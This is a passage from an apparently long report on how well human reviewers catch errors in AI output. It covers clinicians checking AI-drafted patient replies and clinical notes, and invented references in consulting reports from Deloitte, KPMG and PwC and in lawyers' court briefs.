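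Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier experiments. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. A timer that keeps an "approve" button inactive for 30 seconds may therefore do little good.

### Highlighted passages

Software can mark the passages most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators who corrected machine translations into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 translators worked on the same 64 documents, either without highlights or with highlights from one of three sources. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors than those without highlights.

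Highlights didn't consistently make the translators faster, and the gain in overall quality was small. Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest they had. Some found the highlights distracting. The Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while the Dutch translators edited about a third less. With only three translators per condition in each language, individual habits could account for some of this difference.

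Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested how much detail a highlight should give. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI answers that sometimes contained planted errors. They could open the source documents but had only five minutes for each set of questions. GPT-5 flagged suspicious sentences:

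| What participants saw | Quiz answers correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1 |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4 |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported claims | 87.5 |
| Separate colours plus written explanations | 86.9 |

All three kinds of highlight worked clearly better than none, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Participants still tended to rank the more detailed displays as more useful. With explanations, they opened the source documents about nine times per 20 sets of questions, compared with 12 times with only the two colours. The evidence for that drop is weak, but people reading the explanation instead of the source could explain it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a related problem in a question-answering experiment, where explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect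 answers. Links to sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

Wrong highlights may reduce accuracy. In an extra round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the items. Participants answered 78.6 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 90.0 percent for the items with normal labels. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty.

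Highlighting uncertain passages, even accurately, can make reviewers less careful with the rest of the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for marking such passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The method is also weakest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim, because it then finds little uncertainty to mark. An editing tool that uses these highlights should tell reviewers that the unmarked sentences are unchecked.

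## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Most of the reviewer studies described so far are experiments. Evidence from daily work comes from some large hospital systems, where an AI drafts replies to patients' messages and a clinician must check each one before it goes out.

Patients can ask about a test result or a side effect through a hospital's portal, a secure website connected to the medical record. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that nearly 90 percent of US health systems have such a portal. The number of messages rose by 157 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high.

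*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch university hospital used GPT-4 to draft replies in spring 2024. The system sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications and paperwork. It then gave GPT-4 the instructions for that category, the message, and details from the patient's chart, such as allergies and future appointments. The clinician saw the draft with the patient's message and could start from the draft or from a blank reply, but had no button to send the draft straight to the patient.

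This arrangement has several of the five properties of a working checkpoint. The clinician who answers is a named reviewer who has the authority to reject the draft and can check it against the patient's message and chart. Time for review is more limited. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite research that clinicians spend about 50 minutes a day on their inbox, more than a third of it outside working hours. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a patient may act on a reply before anyone corrects it.

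### Most drafts go unused

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They started from the AI's draft 19.4 percent of the time, and this rate rose from 12 to 20 percent as the health system refined its prompts. When they used a draft, they finished 6.76 percent sooner. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered.

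NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the times behind that percentage, a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. It adds that the time people spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the saving. By a rough calculation, these professionals would answer about 200 of every 1,000 messages and start from the draft in about 39 cases, saving about 16 minutes at 24 seconds each. Spending one second on each of the other 961 drafts would cancel that saving.

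Even the 24-second saving may be an overestimate, because the professionals chose when to use a draft and may have chosen it for easy messages that they would have answered quickly anyway. The researchers suggest that the hospital could improve the balance by drafting replies only to messages that are likely to need one.

Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) report similar figures in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, a study of 27 physicians in Wisconsin between April and December 2023. The physicians used 1,327 of 7,605 GPT-4 drafts, or 17.5 percent. They sent only 2.6 percent of all the drafts, or about 15 percent of those they used, unchanged or nearly so. They heavily changed almost half of the drafts they used.

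Halfway through the study, the hospital introduced a better prompt. The share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0 to 8.2 percent, but they didn't use the drafts any more often. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the physicians had already made up their minds about the tool. Use rose to 35.8 percent only after 17 nurses joined and the hospital provided more training.

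Clinicians can also be counted as using a draft when they keep very little of it. In the Dutch study, 100 clinicians started from the draft in 58 percent of 919 replies, but in more than half of those cases, less than 10 percent of the draft's wording matched the reply they sent. Only about a quarter of all the replies kept a meaningful amount of the draft. Neurologists started from the draft 95 percent of the time and oncologists 21 percent, although every specialty had the same prompts.

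### Less typing, more reading

A draft gives the clinician something extra to read before replying. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 study in San Diego. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get GPT-4 drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who never got them. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by 21.8 percent and reply length by 17.9 percent, while writing time didn't change significantly. In the group that started first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds per message.

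The Dutch study shows where the time goes. These are median times in seconds, so the reading and writing times don't add up to the totals:

| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, keeping less than 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more reading. Those who started from the draft and then discarded most of it seem to have spent extra time reading without saving time on writing, although the differences in total time could be due to chance. Replies that kept much of the draft were 54 words long, compared with 34 for those written from scratch. A worried patient may welcome the extra words but has more to read before reaching the instruction that matters.

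In one of the earliest pilots, which Hu and colleagues include in their review, 162 clinicians used about 20 percent of the drafts. Their reading and writing times did not change, but their ratings of workload and exhaustion fell significantly. Starting from a draft may take less mental effort than starting from nothing, even when it takes just as long. However, only 73 of the clinicians completed the surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer.

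### How far the drafts are from what a doctor would write

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate how much clinicians would edit AI drafts without observing them edit. They used 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at Dartmouth Health, a largely rural health system in the United States. They trained models on 144,000 of these and drew their test cases from the rest. The three test sets had 700 cases in total, including 100 built around partly invented messages.

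For each case, the researchers gave a model a patient's message and a summary of the medical record, and the model drafted a reply. A second model then checked each sentence of a clinician's reply to the same message for matching content in the draft. The clinician would have to add any sentence that had no match and delete anything in the draft that remained unmatched.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, covered 43 percent of what the clinician had written, but only 20 percent of its draft was content the clinician wanted. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26 percent reduction in editing. A much smaller model they had trained did about as well.

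The drafts failed most clearly where the clinician needed to ask the patient a question. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that the drug might call for changes in diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies and about medication in 30 percent. Three small open models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2 percent of their drafts and about medication in 5 percent. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 percent of their drafts, compared with 34 percent for clinicians, and a treatment plan in 82 percent, compared with 19 percent. A draft that explains the problem and proposes a treatment looks more complete than one that asks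 a question, so a busy reviewer may not notice that the question is missing. After the researchers trained the same models to prefer replies that clinicians would write, the share of drafts that asked about symptoms rose from 2 to 29 percent.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, told Dartmouth that a doctor who has to change 75 percent of a message may spend more time and energy editing it than writing one from scratch. He guessed that the figure has to fall below 30 percent before drafts bring a substantial benefit. Even the best drafts in the study needed far more changes than that. But the study measured text, not time, so it can't show that editing takes longer than writing.

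The measure probably also overstates how much editing doctors would do. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it reduced the estimated editing by only 24 percent, slightly less than the best AI draft did. Good clinicians answer the same message differently, and the measure counts each difference as work, which would be right only if doctors always edited a draft until it said what they would have written themselves.

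### When the draft changes the doctor's answer

Doctors don't always do that, according to a simulation in Boston in 2023. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had GPT-4 invent 100 messages from cancer patients, which an oncologist corrected for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

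The replies doctors wrote without AI averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the edited versions. The drafts contained more education, more advice on self-care and more about what to do if things got worse than the doctors' own replies. They were less likely to include instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. In content, the edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to the replies doctors wrote unaided.

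The doctors also agreed with one another more when they edited AI drafts. Agreement on the content of replies was 0.10 for those they wrote themselves and 0.52 for those they edited, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Patients might benefit if the answer depends less on which doctor is on duty. But the researchers worry that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own. If a draft misjudges how urgent a problem is, greater agreement means that more patients get the wrong answer.

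The drafts' main weakness was their handling of urgency. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1 percent), the oncologists judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm, and in one more they judged that it would risk death. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how serious the situation was or failed to convey it. These figures come from a 2023 model answering invented questions from cancer patients, who are more likely than most patients to have an emergency, so they shouldn't be applied to current models or to routine questions. They also don't show how often the oncologists would notice such risks in ordinary work, because here a survey asked about them.

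PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. Even so, 90 percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

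The medical reference service epocrates also reports that 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Since the physicians missed the errors in about 67 percent of the faulty drafts, they must have edited roughly a quarter of them and left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would therefore count many drafts that still contain errors as carefully reviewed.

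The physicians in San Diego were more careful with at least some messages. In one of the three examples that Tai-Seale and colleagues published, the draft included an offer to prescribe a higher dose and a recommendation for an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the draft's remarks about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a concern about side effects and asked what the patient thought. Another physician kept only the first sentence of a draft that mentioned a possible X-ray for a sore elbow, and explained why an examination should come first.

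Over-reliance can be common even when most drafts go unused. In New York, clinicians were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable, informative and slightly warmer in tone. They can judge those qualities at a glance, but none of them shows that the advice is right. To check whether a draft has missed an emergency, a clinician has to think about the patient and perhaps open the chart. Clinicians can therefore reject four drafts in five for being wordy or off the point and still miss a serious error in the fifth. Low use means that fewer patients receive AI text, but it is weak evidence of how carefully clinicians checked the drafts they sent.

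### What review of clinical notes catches

Older evidence from clinical notes is more favourable to review. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write notes, cite a study in which human review cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That study is by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who followed 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care. The original paper shows that the improvement came in two steps:

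| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7 |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 7.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, and the physicians then reduced it to 21, removing about half of what was left. The physicians' check was useful, but much less so than one might infer from the drop from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Few hospitals that use AI drafts have a professional editor correct them before the doctor sees them.

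The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study also had an advantage over doctors who review AI-drafted replies. They had dictated the notes, so they knew what each one was supposed to say, although half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature. A doctor who opens a patient's message and finds a reply already drafted may have no reply of their own in mind to compare it with.

Some errors are obvious even to someone who never heard the recording, as when the software wrote that a patient was "driving an Academy" (the physician had said "a Camry"). In another note, the physician listed allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye, but the software wrote only "yellow dye". Nothing in the shorter list looks wrong. To find the omission, a reviewer has to remember the other three allergies or look them up.

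Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician corrected one omission. The dictated prescription was for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN" (as needed). The signed note left out "PRN", so it read as an instruction to take the drug every four hours regardless of pain. AI rewrites can drop qualifiers in the same way.

The totals also suggest that deletions are harder to catch than other errors, though the difference is modest. Deletions made up 34.7 percent of the errors in the software's version and 40.5 percent in the signed notes. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, deletions fell by 24 percent and all other errors by 32 percent. Most of these errors were in everyday words and did no harm, so the figures don't show how much harder it is to find a dangerous omission.

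Newer systems go beyond dictation by recording the whole consultation, transcribing it and having a language model write the note, which the clinician then approves. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47 percent of the sentences in such notes, and omissions affecting 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. About 44 percent of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions. These rates imply about 0.6 serious inventions per 100 note sentences and about 0.6 serious omissions per 100 transcript sentences. Because a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions. Omissions are also harder to find for a clinician who reads only the finished note.

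Handwritten notes are also an imperfect standard. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to leave information out but more likely to add irrelevant or invented detail. Checking also takes much longer than drafting. In one system comparison, a first draft was ready about a minute after a 15-minute consultation, while clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

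### Whether the doctor's check is enough

In *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, a perspective article in *NEJM AI*, Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard question the assumption behind all these systems, that keeping a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard in healthcare. According to a summary in OncoDaily's *Rural Cancer Care*, they argue that reviewing AI text adds to clinicians' mental burden and shifts accountability for the AI's mistakes onto them. They call for more usable tools, joint work on assuring the tools' safety, and shared responsibility when something goes wrong.

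The evidence suggests that nobody should assume the doctor's check contains the risk. Physicians in the Biro simulation corrected only about a third of the faulty drafts, and laboratory work on automation bias gives reasons to expect such misses. The check can still help, since physicians removed about half of the remaining serious errors from dictated notes. A hospital needs to measure how much its own reviewers catch before it relies on them.

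In San Diego, a reply that began as an AI draft carried a default statement that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. This disclosed the use of AI, but it also assured the patient of a review that may have lasted only 30 seconds. In Wisconsin, the hospital told patients that it might use AI to draft replies but didn't label individual messages, so patients couldn't tell which ones to read with more care.

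Many clinicians would say that the tools make their work more bearable, and that this matters too. In one live study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 72 percent of the clinicians surveyed believed the drafts could reduce their mental load, though only 41 percent thought they could save time in the inbox. In another, more than 90 percent of nurses said the tool improved efficiency, empathy and tone. For AI-written notes, O'Kane and colleagues cite a large survey in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6 to 29.4 percent. Most such studies had no control group, but clinicians at many hospitals reported relief. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that use was low and time savings were inconsistent in live pilots, but that clinicians widely felt less burdened.

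Relief is a real benefit, and exhausted doctors aren't safe. But doctors' relief doesn't show that the drafts are safe, because they would feel it whether a draft saved them typing or thinking about the patient. In the Biro simulation, 80 percent of the physicians said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, yet they missed most of the errors.

Some clinicians report no relief. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, primary care physicians described checking AI drafts for errors and then editing them again to sound more like themselves. One said the AI's wording wasn't conversational enough. Editing for tone may matter to the patient, but it takes attention that could have gone to the medical content.

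Better models will reduce some of this work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, which makes many hospitals' record systems, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from two systems managed by the researchers' institution, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them much less.

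Completeness and empathy improved most, and correctness improved less. If future drafts improve in the same way, they will become persuasive faster than they become accurate, and doctors will have less reason to look closely at the errors that remain. Cao and colleagues didn't measure how long editing took. They conclude that a person still has to review each reply before it goes to a patient.

In the portal systems, the check comes before the patient sees anything. Nurses interviewed for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* described a looser arrangement in which patients got information directly from the AI and nurses went through the records later. One nurse pointed out that if nurses forget to check, the patient may have wrong information that nobody corrects in time.

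Another option is for the doctor to write first. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* suggests that language models may be best suited to reviewing and refining notes that physicians have written. It warns that doctors who only correct AI notes may gradually lose the diagnostic skills they need to challenge those notes. For messages, a doctor could similarly write the sentence that contains the decision, such as "Please come in today", and have the AI add the explanation and the sympathetic tone. The doctor would then know what the reply was supposed to say and could quickly check that the AI hadn't removed or weakened the instruction. The added text would need checking too, and the doctor would lose some of the relief of not starting from a blank page. None of these studies tested this arrangement, so its effect on errors and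 time is unknown.

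## Invented references in consulting reports and court briefs

Any reader can expose an invented reference by looking for the cited work, whereas a doctor who misses an error in a drafted reply may never find out. Since 2025, outsiders have found false references or unsupported claims in reports from Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, three of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms. Courts have found invented cases in lawyers' briefs. The firms' rules required staff to check such material, and the lawyers had a professional duty to do so.

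### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet conditions such as attending appointments. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it that month.

*Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of emails that DEWR released under freedom of information (FOI) law, includes a list of errors that a journalist sent it on 22 August. Deloitte had cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on five different pages. An article by another academic didn't appear to exist either. Deloitte also got the title of a real article by a third academic, Terry Carney, wrong and used the article to justify a principle of software design,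 although it was about welfare and argued against excessive conditions. Days later, the journalist reported an invented quotation, which Deloitte had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had noticed the problem. He suspected one of the books at once because he had never heard of it and its title was outside Crawford's field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Anyone could have found that the book was missing by searching a library catalogue, even without the expertise that made Rudge suspicious on sight.

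Deloitte explained how the errors arose in a letter of 2 September 2025, published in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The firm wrote that its staff had used AI for two "publishing related tasks" just before issuing the report. They asked it to shorten a summary of the court case, and they gave it their source list and draft citations so that it could complete the citations in the required style. The tools were ChatGPT and an in-house system that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Both tasks were AI rewrites of existing text, so the staff could have compared the results with the originals. If the source list was sound, that comparison should have revealed a book that appeared only in the formatted version.

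According to the same letter, everyone on the team had learned to check AI output against the sources, and their review corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive conceded in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if someone reviewed the output, but less thoroughly than Deloitte's rules required.

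DEWR had also looked at the references. Another set of emails, DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), shows that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before delivery: nine broken links and three problems with page numbers. The invented works may not have been in that draft yet, but checking links could not have found them anyway, because their citations had no links. The published report cites one of the nonexistent books in its second footnote.

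Deloitte repaid its final instalment of A$97,587, about 22 percent of the A$440,000 contract. It also damaged its relationship with its client, DEWR, which had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code but complained that Deloitte never told it that AI had caused the errors in the references. Deloitte supplied a corrected report in September 2025, and DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections in February 2026.

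Deloitte maintains that the errors didn't affect its findings, and DEWR agreed that the recommendations stood. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis. Deloitte hasn't admitted to that much, and its findings may well rest on its interviews and its analysis of the code. But if the findings never depended on the invented works, the footnotes misled readers about where the evidence was.

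According to a summary of the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025), academics complained that Deloitte's corrections replaced some of the false references with real but irrelevant ones. An author who looks for a new source for an existing sentence is likely to find one on the same topic, but it may not support the sentence.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report with case studies of companies that use agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The following June, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an examination of the report's 45 references. GPTZero judged only five accurate. Another 28 seemed to point to real sources but had altered titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to identify.

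GPTZero also compared 33 identifiable sources with the claims they were meant to support. Combining its two sets of verdicts shows how little an accurate reference guarantees:

| Reference | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered, but source identifiable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The numbers are small and some of the verdicts are debatable. One accurate reference may have failed only because its footnote was two paragraphs out of place, and GPTZero marked another source down for poor quality, which is a separate fault. Other failures are hard to dispute. KPMG cited a 2019 press release for a claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but the press release doesn't mention AI. In the source for a case study of the Dutch company KPN, the "agents" are human employees.

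The best evidence against the report came from the organisations it described, which know what AI systems they have and don't sell a citation checker. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's accounts of their AI use were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. The firm said it expected its staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". That statement leaves open whether anyone followed the guidelines for this report.

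The report was public marketing, so KPMG had no client fee to refund. But it had been online for more than seven months. KPMG could delete its own copy, but not the coverage in trade publications and a Czech newspaper, or the answers in which GPTZero showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report.

### PwC's reports from the Middle East

The PwC case became public at the end of July 2026, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), and drew more coverage in August. It concerned four reports that PwC Middle East had published since 2024. In the instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* about these reports, only four references met GPTZero's definition of a fake. Most of the other examples were real sources that didn't support the claims they were cited for.

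One report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million, but the source it cited gave 3.58 million. For a graphic on "global megatrends", PwC cited a German bus association's official statement, which had nothing to do with megatrends.

The most serious claim was that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used "Citizen Pulse", a PwC system for analysing public feedback. None of the four cited pages mentions it. GPTZero suggested that PwC had invented the product, but also found that PwC Australia had run surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023. It is therefore safer to conclude only that PwC gave no evidence that these public bodies used the system, since the product may have existed.

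The only visible consequence for PwC so far is embarrassment. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports that the firm told the *Financial Times* it has quality control processes "we expect all our people to adhere to". The Decoder adds that PwC was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" and didn't explain how the errors had arisen. New citations would fix the four fakes but not the figure for charging points, which is wrong whatever source is cited.

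### What the errors reveal about AI use

Only Deloitte has confirmed that AI caused its false references. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement in KPMG's case as unconfirmed. GPTZero infers that AI was involved because almost all of KPMG's references had reworded titles, and a person copying a reference has no reason to reword its title. The inference is reasonable, but GPTZero advertises its own checking tool at the end of the article that makes it.

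A link in a PwC report contains a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, so someone very probably used ChatGPT to find that source, but the tag can't show who wrote the sentence that cites it. The AI detector GPTZero gave one PwC report an 84 percent chance of being entirely AI-generated. Such scores are weaker evidence, since critics have often faulted AI detectors for flagging human writing.

False references and AI prose don't always go together. GPTZero also found invented citations in papers that had passed peer review at an AI conference. Its co-founder Edward Tian told Fortune (2026) that about half of those papers seemed to be AI-generated or to contain a lot of AI text. As Deloitte's case shows, a person can write a document and use AI only for the reference list.

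Whether a person or AI made the errors matters less for judging the review. PwC's reports also contained mistakes that GPTZero attributes to people, such as a repeated paragraph and a missing reference number. A careful reader would have caught those.

### A lawyer's duty to check

Courts have stricter rules. A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal civil case certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. State courts have similar rules. Judges follow earlier decisions, so an invented case gives the court a false reason to rule for one side.

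Three state supreme court decisions from 2026 had a range of outcomes. *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors ‘Lacks Credibility’* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court found at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations and didn't believe the lawyer's explanations. The other side alleged that AI had produced the false citations. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) describes a New Mexico case in which the lawyer admitted using ChatGPT to summarise a trial. The third case is *State v. Smith*, also from Nebraska.

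| Case | What was false | AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prososki v. Regan*, March | At least 20 citations, some inaccurate and some invented | Alleged | Brief struck out, appeal dismissed, disciplinary referral |
| New Mexico murder appeal, September | Witnesses and police testimony | Admitted | $5,000 fine, contempt of court, disciplinary referral |
| *State v. Smith*, December | Two cases | Denied | Citations and related arguments struck out, disciplinary referral |

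Three cases are too few to establish a typical sanction, but all three lawyers now face a disciplinary process that could harm them more than the court's penalty. Clients can suffer too. In *Prososki*, the lawyer asked to file a corrected brief, but the court dismissed the appeal instead.

The New Mexico lawyer's mistake concerned a summary that was supposed to reflect the trial transcript, rather than a false citation in the usual sense. Olaque (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*, quotes the lawyer as saying, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings". As with Deloitte's summary of a court case, the original was available, and the failure was in not checking the summary against it.

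### *State v. Smith* and the denial of AI use

The Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith* on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer in this criminal appeal admitted that two cases in the brief didn't exist and that the checking had been insufficient, and she couldn't explain how the cases had got there. But she told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the relevant section.

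The court didn't determine where the cases came from. It removed them from the brief, along with the arguments that relied on them, and repeated that lawyers have to verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

This rule means courts don't have to determine whether an AI invented a case, which they might not be able to do. A judge can look up a case to check whether it exists, but proving that an AI invented it could require records from several devices and services. Even a lawyer's honest denial might not be enough, because a lawyer can write every word of a brief and still copy a citation from a colleague's document without knowing that an AI supplied it.

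The milder result in *Smith* may reflect the smaller number of false citations. It may also reflect the type of case, since dismissing a criminal appeal would have punished the defendant for the lawyer's failure.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the number of cases

So far there is no sign that they have. In September 2026, Scarcella still described a growing number of cases in which judges had disciplined lawyers for not properly checking AI-generated filings. One of the New Mexico justices told the lawyer that the problem was a front-page story "every single day", so publicity had evidently not been enough. In Nebraska, *Smith* came less than nine months after the same court threw out the appeal in *Prososki*, although the *Smith* brief may have been written before that warning.

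A rising number of cases doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect. If the number of AI-assisted briefs tripled while the number of false ones doubled, the rate of false briefs would fall by a third. Judges and opposing lawyers are also more alert to the problem now, so they find more cases. Measuring deterrence would require regular checks on a random sample of filings, including those nobody had complained about.

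Even the number of known cases depends on what is counted. Newsroom America describes a public tracker of AI failures in many settings, which listed 48 incidents on the day of the *Smith* decision. The tracker included *Smith* even though its published rules exclude rulings that don't establish where a false citation came from. *Smith* should be included in a count of failed checks, but not in a count of proven AI errors. A count of failed checks is more useful for judging whether lawyers are doing their duty, and it would be much larger than the tracker's total if it covered every court.

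Fines also can't deter people who believe an AI's summary is reliable, because they don't know they are taking a risk. The New Mexico lawyer, for example, told Reuters he hadn't understood how far an AI could invent facts.

### Why courts catch what consulting firms publish

In court, an opponent benefits from finding a false citation, and the judge needs to read the cited cases anyway. Legal citations also follow a standard form that identifies a single decision. A consulting report has no opponent to check it, its references are often too short to trace, and its polished look discourages readers from trying to trace them. Rudge found the errors in Deloitte's report because he happened to know the field. KPMG's and PwC's reports stayed online until a company with a product to promote examined them.

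The briefs and reports also differ in who was responsible. A lawyer answered personally for each brief, while KPMG and PwC responded publicly with statements about what they expect of "all our people", without identifying anyone who was supposed to open the sources. The first requirement of a working checkpoint is a named reviewer, which a policy addressed to everyone doesn't provide.

Personal responsibility evidently doesn't guarantee a check, since all three lawyers had it. It does make it possible to identify quickly and with certainty who failed to check.

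A reviewer can spot an invented book with a catalogue and a few minutes, whereas spotting a dangerous error in a drafted reply to a patient takes expertise. At two minutes each, one person could have looked up all 45 of KPMG's references in an hour and a half. When so many errors remain that such an easy check would have caught, the most likely explanation is that nobody did the check, or that someone marked it as done without doing it.

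### What a reference checkpoint would consist of

The cases suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. The author gives the reviewer a link or a copy of every source, with the page that supports the claim.
2. After the last AI edit, a named reviewer opens each source and compares its author, title, date and publisher with the reference.
3. The reviewer reads the supporting passage beside the sentence that cites it and decides whether it justifies the sentence.
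4. The reviewer records the result and returns any failure to the author before publication.

The first step matters because searching for a badly described source is slow. GPTZero's investigators had to hunt for the sources behind KPMG's references, which lacked links and often named the wrong author. The document's author can identify a source in seconds if they have read it. The reviewer should therefore treat "unable to find" as a failure for the author to fix, rather than keep searching.

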